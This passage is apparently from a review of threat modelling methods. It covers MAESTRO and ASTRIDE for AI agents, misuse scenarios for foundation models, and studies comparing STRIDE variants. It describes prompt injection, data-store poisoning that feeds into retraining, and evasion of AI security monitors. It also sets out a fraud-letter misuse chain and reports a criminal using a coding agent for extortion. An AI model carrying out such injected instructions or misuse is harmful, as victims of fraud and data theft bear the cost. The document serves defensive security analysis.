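*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) introduced MAESTRO for systems in which agents act on their own or work with other agents. A team divides the system into seven layers and starts with a ready-made list of threats for each. The examples below are adapted from those lists.

| Layer | What belongs to it | Threats listed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
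| 1. Foundation models | The underlying model | 6 | A competitor copies the model through queries |
| 2. Data operations | Databases and document retrieval | 6 | Someone plants false data in a document store |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Toolkits for building agents | 6 | A software library contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and cloud services | 6 | An intruder uses the servers to mine cryptocurrency |
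| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | 6 | Logs expose customers' data |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls across all layers, including AI security agents | 7 | An attacker gets past an AI security monitor |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Contact with users, other agents and marketplaces | 13 | A hostile agent poses as a legitimate one |

These lists contain 50 threats in total, although in a comparison Tech Jacks Solutions counts 39 in MAESTRO. Threats such as data poisoning and denial of service appear in several layers. Some entries, such as bias in a security agent, need no attacker, so they would not count as threats in the narrow sense.

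After going through each layer, the team looks for attacks that cross from one layer to another. In Huang's example, an attacker exploits a weakness in the infrastructure (layer 4), reaches the running agent and puts malicious data into its data store (layer 2). The next update trains the model on those data (layer 1). The team then rates the risks, plans safeguards and monitors the system for new threats.

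This search across layers addresses a weakness of the STRIDE table, which lists the hidden instruction and the leaked record under separate elements. But Huang gives only five general kinds of cross-layer threat, such as data leakage and attacks through suppliers, and no systematic way to look for them. The seven layers form 21 pairs, and an attack may cross three or more layers. As with the Security Cards, the team has no record of which combinations it skipped.

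Prompt injection is also hard to find in MAESTRO. It is not in any of the seven lists, though Huang mentions it later as a threat to conversational agents with few restrictions. A team working on the e-mail assistant might recognise the hidden line as a compromised retrieval process in layer 2, a failure to validate input in layer 3 or a manipulated goal in layer 7. The team could list the same attack three times, or omit it because they decided at each layer that it belonged to another.

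Huang, Lambros and colleagues (2025), in *AAGATE*, applied MAESTRO's layers to their own platform for controlling agents. The platform sends every external request, database query and file operation through a single gateway, so the team can see in one place everything the agent tries to do, including data flows missing from the system diagram. Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), who did not develop MAESTRO, applied it in *Securing Agentic AI* to a prototype agent that monitors computer networks.

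By February 2026, Leath and Huang were describing the framework as a conceptual map and trying to build it into developers' routine checks (*Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, 2026). In June the Cloud Security Alliance, the industry body behind MAESTRO, released a second version for public review. *MAESTRO v2* (2026) has ten layers in three groups, and the extra layers give more room to governance, safety, monitoring and identity. A company that used the first version will have to re-sort its old threats before comparing them with a new list.

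### ASTRIDE: a seventh threat type

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps the six STRIDE types and adds A, for attacks specific to AI agents. Its main examples are prompt injection, hostile material in an agent's context or memory, interference with the agent's reasoning, and unsafe use of tools.

The change is easy to adopt. If the e-mail assistant's team considered A only at the four processes that use a model, the number of pairs would rise from 166 to 170. To complete the table, an analyst would have to consider attacks on the model, which can be overlooked when prompt injection has to fit under "elevation of privilege".

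The original six types describe what goes wrong, such as a leak or a loss of service, while the new type, A, describes what the attacker targets. A hidden instruction that leaks a record therefore belongs under both A and information disclosure. This overlap does no harm while a team is looking for threats, but it makes counts by type hard to compare. Analysts can also learn little from the letter A without its examples, which make it a short catalogue inside the checklist.

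Bandara and colleagues also automated the analysis. Three image-reading models analyse the system diagram separately, and a language model combines their findings into one threat list. The image-reading models were trained on about 1,200 artificial examples.

### The methods compared

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from their own authors, who usually chose the example and judged the result. ThreatFinderAI is a partial exception, because seven people outside the project's expert group used it, and the experts compared the users' threat lists with their own earlier list.

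| Method | What the team works through | Where the threats come from | Agents and suppliers | Validation by its authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE-AI (Mauri and Damiani) | Assets over the model's life | Possible failures, matched to properties and STRIDE | No separate treatment of agents; covers data from outside sources | One industrial example |
| ADMIn | Stages of development and use | Attacks in the research literature | No place for agents' tools; the diagram includes training, whoever does it | Two systems, with their developers |
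| ThreatFinderAI | Assets in a diagram | ENISA, OWASP AI Exchange and ATLAS | Covers language models; the user draws the supplier's work too | Seven users and one law firm |
| MAESTRO | Seven layers, now ten | A list for each layer, plus threats across layers | Designed for agents; includes attacks through suppliers | None in the original; later applied to the author's own platform |
| ASTRIDE | Elements of a diagram | STRIDE plus agent-specific attacks | Designed for agents; no separate type for suppliers | Training curves and sample outputs |

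A company that rents its model can't check many of the checklist's entries. The e-mail assistant's owner, for example, doesn't know who labelled the supplier's data or who can change the weights. It can ask the supplier and keep any unanswered questions on its threat list, instead of deleting the stages it can't see.

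## How are misuse routes listed when the system works as intended?

Suppose a fraudster asks a public chatbot for a polite letter telling a supplier's customers that the supplier's bank details have changed, and the chatbot writes it. A team applying STRIDE to the chatbot would find nothing wrong at any element of its diagram. The firm that receives the letter faces a clear case of spoofing, but its inbox isn't on the diagram, which ends where the chatbot's answer reaches the user.

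The wording of the letter doesn't reveal the threat either, because honest suppliers often change banks and write to their customers about it. This letter is harmful because of who sends it and why, which a checklist of security properties doesn't record.

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers of general-purpose models, distinguishes breaking into a system (unauthorised access) from using legitimate access for a forbidden purpose (unauthorised use). Examples of unauthorised use include jailbreaking the model and violating the terms of service. Testers can look for jailbreaks, but some misuse needs none because the model answers a plain request. NIST may divide its incident-response advice in a similar way. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents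 and possibly a second on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions.

### Scenarios

A team can list ways to misuse a general-purpose model by writing scenarios. Each scenario describes an actor, an aim, what the model adds, the obstacles that remain and the harm. These scenarios resemble the misuse cases that teams write for an invented attacker, but what the model adds is a new element. To assess it, the team has to compare the actor's chances of success with and without the model. NIST calls this difference marginal risk.

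NIST recommends breaking a misuse plan into the chain of tasks it requires, because a model often helps with only some of them. One such plan is for fraudsters to write to small firms, posing as their suppliers, to get them to pay invoices into the wrong account.

| Task | What the model adds | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Choose firms to target | Summarises public information quickly | Lists of a supplier's customers are usually private |
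| Write the letters | Fluent, personal text in many languages | The model may refuse, or its developer may notice the pattern |
| Deliver them | Little | Mail filters and checks on the sender |
| Answer replies | Can draft answers, or hold whole conversations if it works as an agent | Wary recipients phone the real supplier |
| Collect the money | Little | Banks' checks on new payees |

Some invented numbers show why the obstacles matter. Writing by hand, the group sends 40 letters a day. Filters let 90% through, 5% of the firms that receive one reply, and 10% of those pay:

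40 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.18 payments a day

With a model, the group sends 4,000 letters a day. The volume triggers the filters, which now let only 30% through, so 1,200 letters arrive and 60 firms reply. If the group can handle just 20 replies a day, it gets 2 payments, so 100 times as many letters bring in about 11 times as many payments. If the model also answers the replies, the group gets 6 payments a day, or about 33 times as many as without it. A team that looked only at how well the model writes letters would miss the extra payments that come from answering replies.

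The result also depends on the alternatives available to the group. NIST advises developers to consider the tools that actors already have, including other models. If a free model already writes convincing letters, a developer can correctly conclude that its new model adds little. Every other developer can conclude the same about its own model, even if their models together make fraud steadily cheaper.

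One capability can also need several scenarios, because different people would use it differently. NIST's example is a tool that finds software flaws, which could be used by a criminal group or a state. In the fraud case, the employee with access to the e-mail assistant needs only one good letter, and he already knows which customer pays without checking. A limit on the number of messages per account would slow the three fraudsters but not him.

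### What official texts ask for

Under the second draft of NIST's voluntary guide, developers should write "threat profiles", its name for misuse scenarios, before they train a model. They can't test the model yet, so they forecast its abilities from similar models already in use. They then estimate how likely and how serious the harm in each profile would be. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists no step after the consultation on this draft closed in March 2025.

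Two of the records that NIST suggests developers keep relate directly to the quality of the list. In one, developers explain why they think their profiles cover enough ground. In the other, they compare earlier risk assessments, where possible, with what similar models later did in the world. This comparison could reveal both false positives and false negatives, but only after release.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but it gives companies a way to meet legal duties under the AI Act. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The part on misuse, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to the most advanced models. Its lead drafters assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

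Companies that sign the chapter must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. They must also search for others under five broad headings, such as public health and fundamental rights. For each risk they identify, they develop scenarios, model the paths that could lead to harm, and estimate its probability and severity. The chapter calls this "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

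The chapter lets each company choose the number of scenarios and their level of detail, provided they are "appropriate". Testers must later get at least as much out of the model as the misuse actors in the scenarios could, so a company that imagines only lone beginners can justify a weaker test than one that also imagines a well-funded team.

Mass-produced fraud letters may not count as a systemic risk under the chapter. They might be harmful manipulation, which includes deceiving large populations through personalised targeting, but a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much older models can write a convincing letter. The case for including fraud is stronger when an agent runs thousands of conversations.

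### From a scenario to a threshold

A company deciding whether to release a model needs criteria it can measure, which a scenario alone does not provide. Under the EU chapter, signatories therefore define risk tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier that their model has not reached. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has published a template for this, which bases the decision that a tier is unacceptable on test results, threat modelling, the scale and probability of harm, and a margin for error.

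Laboratories began setting such thresholds before the Code existed. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared eight AI companies' practices with the Code and listed frameworks for five of them, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. One threshold in that version was a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This threshold still identifies the actor, the model's contribution and the harm. A model that crossed it needed stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic has since distinguished a lower threshold, for known types of chemical and biological weapon, from a higher one for novel weapons. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats that model as having reached the lower threshold.

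A threshold like this largely leaves out the remaining obstacles. In the fraud example, a company might set its threshold at a model that can hold 1,000 conversations with recipients unaided. If banks then stopped checking new payees, the same model would enable far more fraud without coming any closer to the threshold. NIST's advice to update risk estimates when the wider world changes addresses this, but following it requires monitoring the banks as well as the model.

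### Lists drawn from observed misuse

Researchers can list misuse routes by collecting cases that have already happened rather than imagining scenarios. In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. The researchers, half of them at Google DeepMind, sorted the tactics into those that exploit what a system can do and those that attack the system itself. Nearly nine in ten cases involved the first kind, and most required little technical skill. Only two of the attacks on systems happened in the real world, and the rest were research demonstrations.

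Scams and fraud made up 18% of the total, behind influencing opinion (27%) and making money from products or services (21%). Of the 45 tactics that Marchal and colleagues linked to scams, 22 were impersonation of a real person, usually with a cloned voice or face, which a team that had imagined only letters would not have expected. Seven involved producing content in bulk, and two involved tailoring it to the target. In one case, a finance worker transferred $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were fakes of his colleagues.

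Some cases broke no rules. For example, consultants to a Philadelphia sheriff used AI to invent favourable news stories for her campaign website. Marchal and colleagues found that such uses often comply with the tools' terms of service, so a company that bases its misuse list on its own rules could miss them.

News reports also cover some kinds of misuse more than others. A fake video of a politician gets wide coverage, while a small firm that pays a false invoice may tell nobody. Every entry on a list of observed misuse has happened, so precision should be high, but nobody knows what share of all misuse reached the press.

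AI companies can see accounts and conversations that journalists can't, and some publish reports on the users they ban. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI described people who mostly added AI to their existing methods to work faster. Anthropic's August 2025 report included a more worrying case, in which a criminal used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, with the agent carrying out much of the work itself. Such a case gives a team with a table like the one above reason to recheck every task marked "little".

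A company's misuse reports cover only the cases it detects among its own users and chooses to publish. They leave out people who run freely available models on their own computers. Scenarios written in advance can cover those people, as well as harms that nobody has caused yet, but some of the scenarios will never happen.

### Tools that prompt developers to foresee harm

Many people who build on a language model have never written a misuse scenario, and two research tools are designed to help them. While a developer drafts instructions for a model, Farsight (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) shows news reports of related incidents and suggests uses, affected people and possible harms, which the developer can edit. In a study with 42 people who build AI prototypes, participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using Farsight, and they found it more useful than existing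 resources.

AHA!, by Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), starts from a description of a planned system. It combines groups of affected people with ways the system could behave badly, and crowd workers and a language model complete a short story for each combination. This produced 4,113 examples of harms for five planned systems. Crowd workers and the model together gave more varied examples than either alone, and nine professionals who reviewed the results found harms they would not have thought of.

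Both tools cover errors and accidents as well as deliberate harm, so these results aren't specifically about misuse. Neither study could show which suggested harms would occur, or how many real harms were missing.

### Testing one route in a laboratory

A team can test the most uncertain part of a scenario, what the model adds, by giving the model to some people and not to others. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* for one of the most serious scenarios, in which a beginner uses a model to acquire dangerous laboratory skills. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model the production of a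 virus. They had no human guidance, and the models' safety filters were off.

Four people with access to AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without access (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. People with access also became less convinced over time that the models were helping them.

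So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the core result runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times it.

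Models may have helped modestly on other measures. A larger share of the group with models completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A pooled analysis of all five tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

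The trial also covers only part of the scenario. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and its materials, which a real actor would have to obtain. They split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. The results therefore don't show that anyone could carry out a whole project. A trial of beginners also reveals little about an expert who uses a model to save time.

The result also cannot be carried over to later models. The trial began in June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, which often gave participants wrong answers on one core task. Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised tools make fewer such errors. People are also getting better at using models, and developers may connect models to software that automates laboratory work. For these reasons, the researchers warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate.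 A new model would need a new trial, and this one took eight weeks in the laboratory and about six more months to reach publication. By then, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all released newer models than the ones participants started with.

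## Which methods find more threats, and which raise more false alarms?

Researchers have tested few threat modelling methods under controlled conditions, and nearly all of those tests used ordinary software, such as a newspaper's publishing system. In the most detailed test, about four in five of the threats teams listed were valid, but the average team found only about a third of the threats it could have found. Comparisons between methods are less certain, partly because the studies counted threats differently.

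### Ten student teams and a digital newspaper

Scandariato and colleagues tested STRIDE with 57 final-year master's students in computer science. In the main part of the study, 41 of them worked in ten teams of three to five. The students attended three lectures of two and a half hours each, then had a four-hour lab session and about ten days at home to analyse the newspaper system from some 50 pages of documentation. Each team could analyse the whole system or just the part that served one group of users.

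To build the reference list, two of the researchers went through the threat trees in Howard and Lipner's book and picked out about 60 end points that could apply to the newspaper. They accepted a team's threat as valid if it matched one of these end points, was possible under the stated assumptions and came with a realistic description. They counted a threat as missed if a team gave no example for an end point. They marked the reports separately and disagreed on fewer than 4% of the 260 threats.

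Average precision was 0.81 and average recall was 0.36. One team raised the average recall by finding 53 of its 55 applicable threats. The median recall was about 0.26, and eight of the ten teams found less than 40% of their applicable threats.

A list's precision did not indicate how complete it was. The team with the highest precision, 0.94, found only 16 of 60 threats. The team that found 53 also had the most false positives, 15, for a precision of 0.78. Short lists could also be inaccurate. The team with the fewest valid threats, 8, also listed 7 invalid ones.

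On average, a team's members worked about 25 hours between them. Excluding the time spent writing up the threats, teams found 1.8 valid threats an hour.

Teams that worked longer did not find more valid threats, and Scandariato and colleagues did not test why. One possible reason is that redrawing a diagram or polishing a write-up takes time but adds no threats to the count. The students also recorded their own hours, and with only ten teams, the study could easily have missed a moderate link between time and results.

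The students' difficulty ratings were a better guide. Teams whose members rated the threat-finding step as harder found more valid threats, with a strong correlation of 0.81. The researchers suggest that people who realise how hard the task is do it better. The cause could also run the other way, since a team that works through more of the trees has more reason to call the task hard. Overall, the students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and when discussing their results at the final exam, they seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

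The mistakes also differed by threat type. For denial of service, teams missed almost three times as many threats as they found. The trees have 20 end points for this type. No particular threat was missed repeatedly, so the researchers had the impression that the number of end points overwhelmed the students. For repudiation, teams listed about as many invalid threats as valid ones. Many of the invalid ones were too vague to assess, and others ignored the assumption that the system kept no logs.

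In the third year, the researchers repeated the study with 16 students in four teams, who first added login and access controls to the newspaper. Their diagrams averaged 47 elements, up from 14, and were about as large as the e-mail assistant's. Each team needed about 74 hours and found only 0.5 valid threats an hour. Precision was 0.76 and recall 0.31. Four teams are too few for firm conclusions, and only one researcher marked their reports, but the results resemble the earlier ones.

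These four teams also showed how an incomplete threat list can still be useful. Before using STRIDE, they had to write down the system's login requirements, and all four just assumed that some kind of login existed. Afterwards, they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, encrypted transmission and expiring sessions, and noticed that customers need a way to check that they are on the genuine site. STRIDE may not account for all of this improvement, because by then the teams had spent much longer thinking about the system.

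### STRIDE, cards and personas compared

The Software Engineering Institute ran a larger comparison in 2015 and 2016, with more than 250 participants ranging from beginners to professionals. According to Mead, each team learned one method and applied it to one of two systems, a drone or an app for aircraft maintenance, then learned a second method and applied it to the other system. The published results cover 13 teams with STRIDE, 23 with the Security Cards and 17 with personas. The STRIDE teams used a "lightweight" version from the car maker Ford.

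The reference list contained the threat types that professionals had identified in the same systems. The institute measured how many of these types the participants found and how often different teams reported the same one. Teams did not report a majority of the valid threats with any method, and for some methods, no team reported certain types.

In this comparison, teams using the cards found a wide range of threats, but their results were uneven, while teams using the personas found a narrower range more consistently. Results also varied greatly among STRIDE teams. Because one group's list may be quite unlike another's, a company that wants unusual ideas could use the cards with several groups and pool the results.

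The evidence on false alarms is weaker. Teams using some methods listed many types of threat that the professionals had not, and Mead's slides leave open whether these were false positives "or just unusual". Shevchenko and colleagues are more definite in a later review from the institute, which attributes many false positives to the cards and few to personas. The review also gives STRIDE a "moderately low" rate of false positives and a moderately high rate of missed threats, but it cites a different source for that, so the ratings of the three methods don't come from a single experiment. Shevchenko and colleagues add that nobody has compared all the methods they review, so they can only speculate about how effective the methods are.

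The cards may also look worse than they are. They are meant to prompt ideas that experts might not have, and a sound idea could count as a false positive if it was missing from the professionals' list.

The design is also weak because a team that had just learned STRIDE's six threat types could have had them in mind when using the cards, which would make the two methods look more alike than they are.

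### Variants of STRIDE

Tuma and Scandariato compared STRIDE per element with STRIDE per interaction in a controlled experiment (*Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, 2018). *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) reports that recall differed significantly between the two versions, but precision and the number of valid threats per hour did not.

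The replication compared the two versions again with 45 students, partly because finding no difference does not prove that two methods are equally good, since a small experiment can fail to detect a real difference. Showing that they are equivalent requires a separate test of whether any difference is small enough to ignore, which the earlier work did not include. Whether they are equivalent matters to companies with few security experts. The interaction-based version has a larger table, which Shostack considers too complex to use without a chart to hand, so most teams would be better off with the simpler version if both worked equally well.

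Tuma and colleagues compared ordinary STRIDE with eSTRIDE, the variant that starts from important assets, at two automotive companies. One was a large truck maker whose analysts did similar work every day. The other was a younger firm that develops and tests self-driving technology, where the participants had little background in security. At each company, one team used STRIDE and another used eSTRIDE on the same system.

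| | Truck maker: STRIDE | Truck maker: eSTRIDE | Self-driving firm: STRIDE | Self-driving firm: eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid threats | 12 | 13 | 40 | 32 |
| False positives | 15 | 0 | 12 | 14 |
| Precision | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| High-priority threats | 4 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| Valid threats per hour | 3.0 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

Within each company, the two teams found valid threats at a similar rate, but the eSTRIDE team found at least twice as many high-priority ones, as eSTRIDE's designers had hoped. eSTRIDE did not help the truck maker's team find those threats sooner, because the team spent most of its first day on the diagram and the assets.

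The eSTRIDE team, which focused on important assets, found all four of the STRIDE team's high-priority threats at the truck maker but missed two of the six at the self-driving firm. Those two may have been outside the paths it examined, or the team may have overlooked them within those paths.

The big difference in precision at the truck maker comes mostly from how fully the teams described the threats they found. Of the STRIDE team's 15 false positives, 13 counted as false because the team had written too little for anyone to judge them. If all 13 were valid, the team's precision would have been 25 / 27, or 0.93.

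The two teams' lists also shared only 6 of the 19 valid threats found at the truck maker and 14 of the 58 found at the self-driving firm. At the truck maker, switching from STRIDE to eSTRIDE changed the number of valid threats by 1, while adding the second team's list to the first raised it by 7.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many threats both teams missed. At the truck maker, the eSTRIDE team found 6 of the STRIDE team's 12 threats. If it found the same share of all the threats in the system, its 13 threats are half of a total of 26. The two teams found 19 between them, so both missed 7. At the self-driving firm, the same calculation gives about 91 threats, with about 33 on neither list. The estimate assumes that all threats are equally easy to find. If some are obvious and others obscure, both teams will tend to find the obvious ones, and the true total is higher. If the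 two methods led the teams to look in different places, the true total is lower.

Each company had only one team for each method, so a single talented analyst could account for much of the difference. The lead researcher, who had also helped design eSTRIDE, decided which threats were valid and consulted the companies' experts only in doubtful cases.

### Attack trees, misuse cases and other diagrams

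In an experiment published in 2009, Andreas Opdahl and Guttorm Sindre had 63 students look for threats with attack trees and with misuse cases. According to a summary by Scandariato and colleagues, the students found more threats with attack trees but liked both methods equally. The experiment did not assess whether the threats were correct or relevant, so the extra ones may have been false alarms.

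Similar experiments have often found no difference in the number of threats. Karpati, Opdahl and Sindre compared misuse cases with a version that also maps the attack onto the system's structure, in an experiment with 33 students described by Scandariato and colleagues. Students found the same number of threats with both methods, but significantly more remedies with the map. In another experiment, Meland, Tøndel and Jensen gave each of seven professionals one of two libraries of ready-made misuse cases and saw no difference in the number or type of threats. With only seven people, the experiment could have shown only a very large difference.

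*Empirical assessment of the perception of graphical threat model acceptability* (Schiele and Gadyatskaya, 2025) compared three kinds of diagram. Attack-defence trees add countermeasures to an attack tree, attack graphs show how each action changes the state of the system, and CORAS diagrams link sources of risk to weaknesses, incidents and assets. The participants were 38 bachelor's students with little technical background. Each used all three kinds, on three different cyberattacks described in news articles.

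The three methods did not differ significantly in acceptability, which combined the students' opinions, the time they took and the quality of their diagrams. Schiele and Gadyatskaya recommend attack-defence trees or CORAS for people like these students, and suspect that attack graphs did worse because there is no convenient software for drawing them. The result is useful to a company that wants managers to take part, but the study did not measure missed threats, because the students were drawing attacks that had already happened and the markers checked whether each diagram followed the rules, was clear and showed some analysis.

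### A field study in New York

Laboratory comparisons can't show whether a threat list prevents attacks. In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues looked for evidence of this at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computer systems. In 2017 they taught 25 of its staff, more than a third of the workforce, Center of Gravity, a method from military planning.

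Each participant starts with the organisation's aim, lists the assets that support it, and picks the one that all the others depend on. They then work out what that asset does, what it needs and how each need could fail. Finally, they consider who or what could exploit each weakness, and plan defences. After an hour of training, the staff took an average of 37 minutes to apply this method to their own jobs.

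Two of the organisation's leaders judged the results together. They accepted the weaknesses identified by each of the 25 participants, the threats identified by 23 of them and the defence plans of 24. As a check, the researchers had included results from a made-up participant, which the leaders rejected. But for 10 of the 23 accepted sets of threats, the leaders chose "somewhat likely" to be accurate, the weakest positive rating. They considered 16 of the 25 plans detailed enough to carry out. One of the others was little more than advice to set up a backup system, test it and control changes better.

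The participants proposed 147 defensive measures. By their own account, about a third were new, and nearly another third improved on existing ones. Over the next 120 days, the measures the organisation adopted blocked 541 attempted intrusions, prevented attackers from taking over five privileged accounts and led to repairs of three flaws in public-facing servers. It is fairly clear that the measures were responsible for these results, because the organisation had put them where it previously had no defences.

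It is unclear how much the method itself helped. The study had no comparison group, because 25 people were too few to divide between methods. Another method, or just an hour of staff discussing what worried them, might have worked as well. The participants had volunteered, so they may have been keener than their colleagues, and nobody counted the threats they missed.

### The results side by side

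| Study | Methods | Participants | False alarms | Threats found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | STRIDE | 41 students in 10 teams | Precision 0.81 | Recall 0.36 |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year | STRIDE | 16 students in 4 teams | Precision 0.76 | Recall 0.31 |
| Mead | STRIDE, Security Cards, personas | Over 250 people | Many with cards and few with personas, according to the later review | No majority with any method; most types with cards |
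| Tuma and Scandariato | STRIDE by element and by interaction | Students | No significant difference in precision | Significant difference in recall |
| Tuma and colleagues, truck maker | STRIDE, eSTRIDE | 2 expert teams | Precision 0.44 and 1.00 | 12 and 13 valid threats; recall not measured |
| Tuma and colleagues, self-driving firm | STRIDE, eSTRIDE | 2 novice teams | Precision 0.77 and 0.70 | 40 and 32 valid threats; recall not measured |
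| Opdahl and Sindre | Attack trees, misuse cases | 63 students | Not assessed | More with attack trees |
| Schiele and Gadyatskaya | Three kinds of diagram | 38 students | Not measured | Not measured |
| Stevens and colleagues | Center of Gravity | 25 security staff | Leaders accepted 23 of 25 sets of threats | Recall not measured |

The columns can't be used to rank the methods, because the reference lists differ so much. In the newspaper study, the list came from the same trees the students used, so recall measured how thoroughly they applied the trees. Overlooking a real threat that was not in the trees did not lower a team's recall, and listing it could count as a false positive. The professionals' list for the drone and the maintenance app was not tied to one method, but it included only threats those professionals had thought of.

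Results also depend on what is counted. Because the newspaper teams used reduction, one example was enough for full credit on an end point. If the researchers had expected every location, the average team would have had 21 valid threats out of 214, or about a tenth. The institute counted types of threat, which are broader than end points, so its finding that no method led to a majority can't show whether teams with cards or personas did better than the students' 0.36.

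The studies also used different kinds of participants, and the effect of this is hard to separate from that of other differences. The novices at the self-driving firm found about three times as many valid threats as the truck maker's experts, but they also had sessions of about five hours a day instead of three, drew larger diagrams and analysed a different system. The students in the newspaper study had less experience than professionals but more training in STRIDE than most practitioners at Microsoft, who had two hours at most. The students' course grade also depended heavily on the project, so they may have tried harder than a busy development team would.

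The choice of system can change the results even within one study. The three newspaper teams that analysed the part for readers and advertisers had recalls of 0.25, 0.63 and 0.96, while the four that chose the part for journalists and managers scored between 0.13 and 0.29. The teams picked their own parts, and with only seven teams, the difference could be due to chance. But if one part of a newspaper system is that much easier to analyse than another, a similar difference between two methods tested on different systems would be weak evidence that one method is better.

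## Why do teams using the same method produce different lists?

The ten student teams in the newspaper study had the same training and documentation, but one found nearly all of its applicable threats and most found less than 40%. Some of this gap may be because the teams chose different parts of the system to analyse, but teams also differ in what they know, what they assume, how they diagram the system, when they stop and how finely they divide their entries.

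### Experience and background

For *Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems in Practice*, Jamil, ben Othmane and Valani (2021) interviewed eleven experts who model threats to computer-controlled machinery, such as vehicles and industrial plants. Most said that the quality of a threat model depends on the analyst's experience and skill and on how thorough the assessment is, and one said it depends on "the expert, nothing else".

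The experts' backgrounds also affected what they looked for. Those from control systems combined methods such as STRIDE with an analysis of how physical parts fail, and considered whether an attacker could take control of a machine. Those from IT concentrated on threats to data. For the same car, a control systems expert might list a false command to the brakes, while an IT expert might list the theft of the driver's location history. Several experts also found it hard to apply their knowledge of one industry to another.

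Jamil and colleagues wanted to compare threat models of a single open-source system, but the volunteers declined, partly because of the time it would take. The interviews therefore show how experts say they work, but not how much their lists differ. Some companies may have better evidence, since managers sometimes ask several experts to model the same system, especially after someone hacks it.

*Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) points out that several earlier studies measured analysts' performance without considering human factors. Training can change what people notice. Sim, Hugenberg and colleagues (2023) found that computer security students were more likely to consider distinct threats and vulnerabilities after an exercise about marginalised and vulnerable groups.

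In *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021) gave 91 master's students and five experienced practitioners the same diagram of a service that delivers invoices and payslips. Everyone worked alone for up to two and a half hours on four of the six STRIDE threat types. The practitioners listed 10.4 threats on average and the students 6.9. Five practitioners are too few for a firm conclusion, and a longer list isn't necessarily better.

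### Assumptions that remove threats

The same 96 people wrote down 640 assumptions, almost as many as the 682 threats they listed. About 59% of the assumptions excluded threats. For example, the assumption "Encryption keys are stored safely" rules out every threat that begins with a stolen key.

The diagram left gaps that participants could fill in different ways. One assumption was that the company used a trustworthy e-mail provider, which would let an analyst skip leaks at the provider. Another was that outside services were not malicious but still could not be trusted, which would give an analyst reason to list those leaks.

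Van Landuyt and Joosen judged 39 of the students' 602 assumptions implausible, and about a quarter of the students made at least one such assumption. One student assumed that delivery reports contained nothing useful to an attacker, although they reveal who has received or read a document. One of the five practitioners also made an implausible assumption.

Only about 30% of the assumptions included their effect on the threat list. Someone who reads "passwords are encrypted" can't tell which threats the team dropped because of it. Van Landuyt and Joosen recommend recording the assumed condition and its effect together, so that a team can restore the excluded threats if the condition is false. In the e-mail assistant, an entry might read: "Only staff write to customer records, so we have left out prompt injection at the report writer." A colleague who knows that the records contain text from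 customers' e-mails could spot the mistake and see which threat to put back.

The study doesn't show how much of the difference between lists came from assumptions. Participants who wrote more assumptions did not list noticeably more or fewer threats, and nobody scored the threats against a reference list. People may leave their most important assumptions unwritten because they don't realise they are making them. When asked to write down their assumptions, 85% of the students found it difficult.

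Reference lists can depend on assumptions too. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) describes a pilot in which 41 master's students had to tell real threats from bogus ones. In one bogus threat, an attacker with no login submits code to a repository on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Mbaka and Tuma reject this threat because owners can set rules that protect the code from such changes. By that reasoning, the answer depends on whether the owner has set those rules, but the only assumption printed with the threat is that the attacker can reach the repository. A student who marked the threat as real may have assumed that the rules were not set, rather than made a mistake.

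### How much the diagram helps

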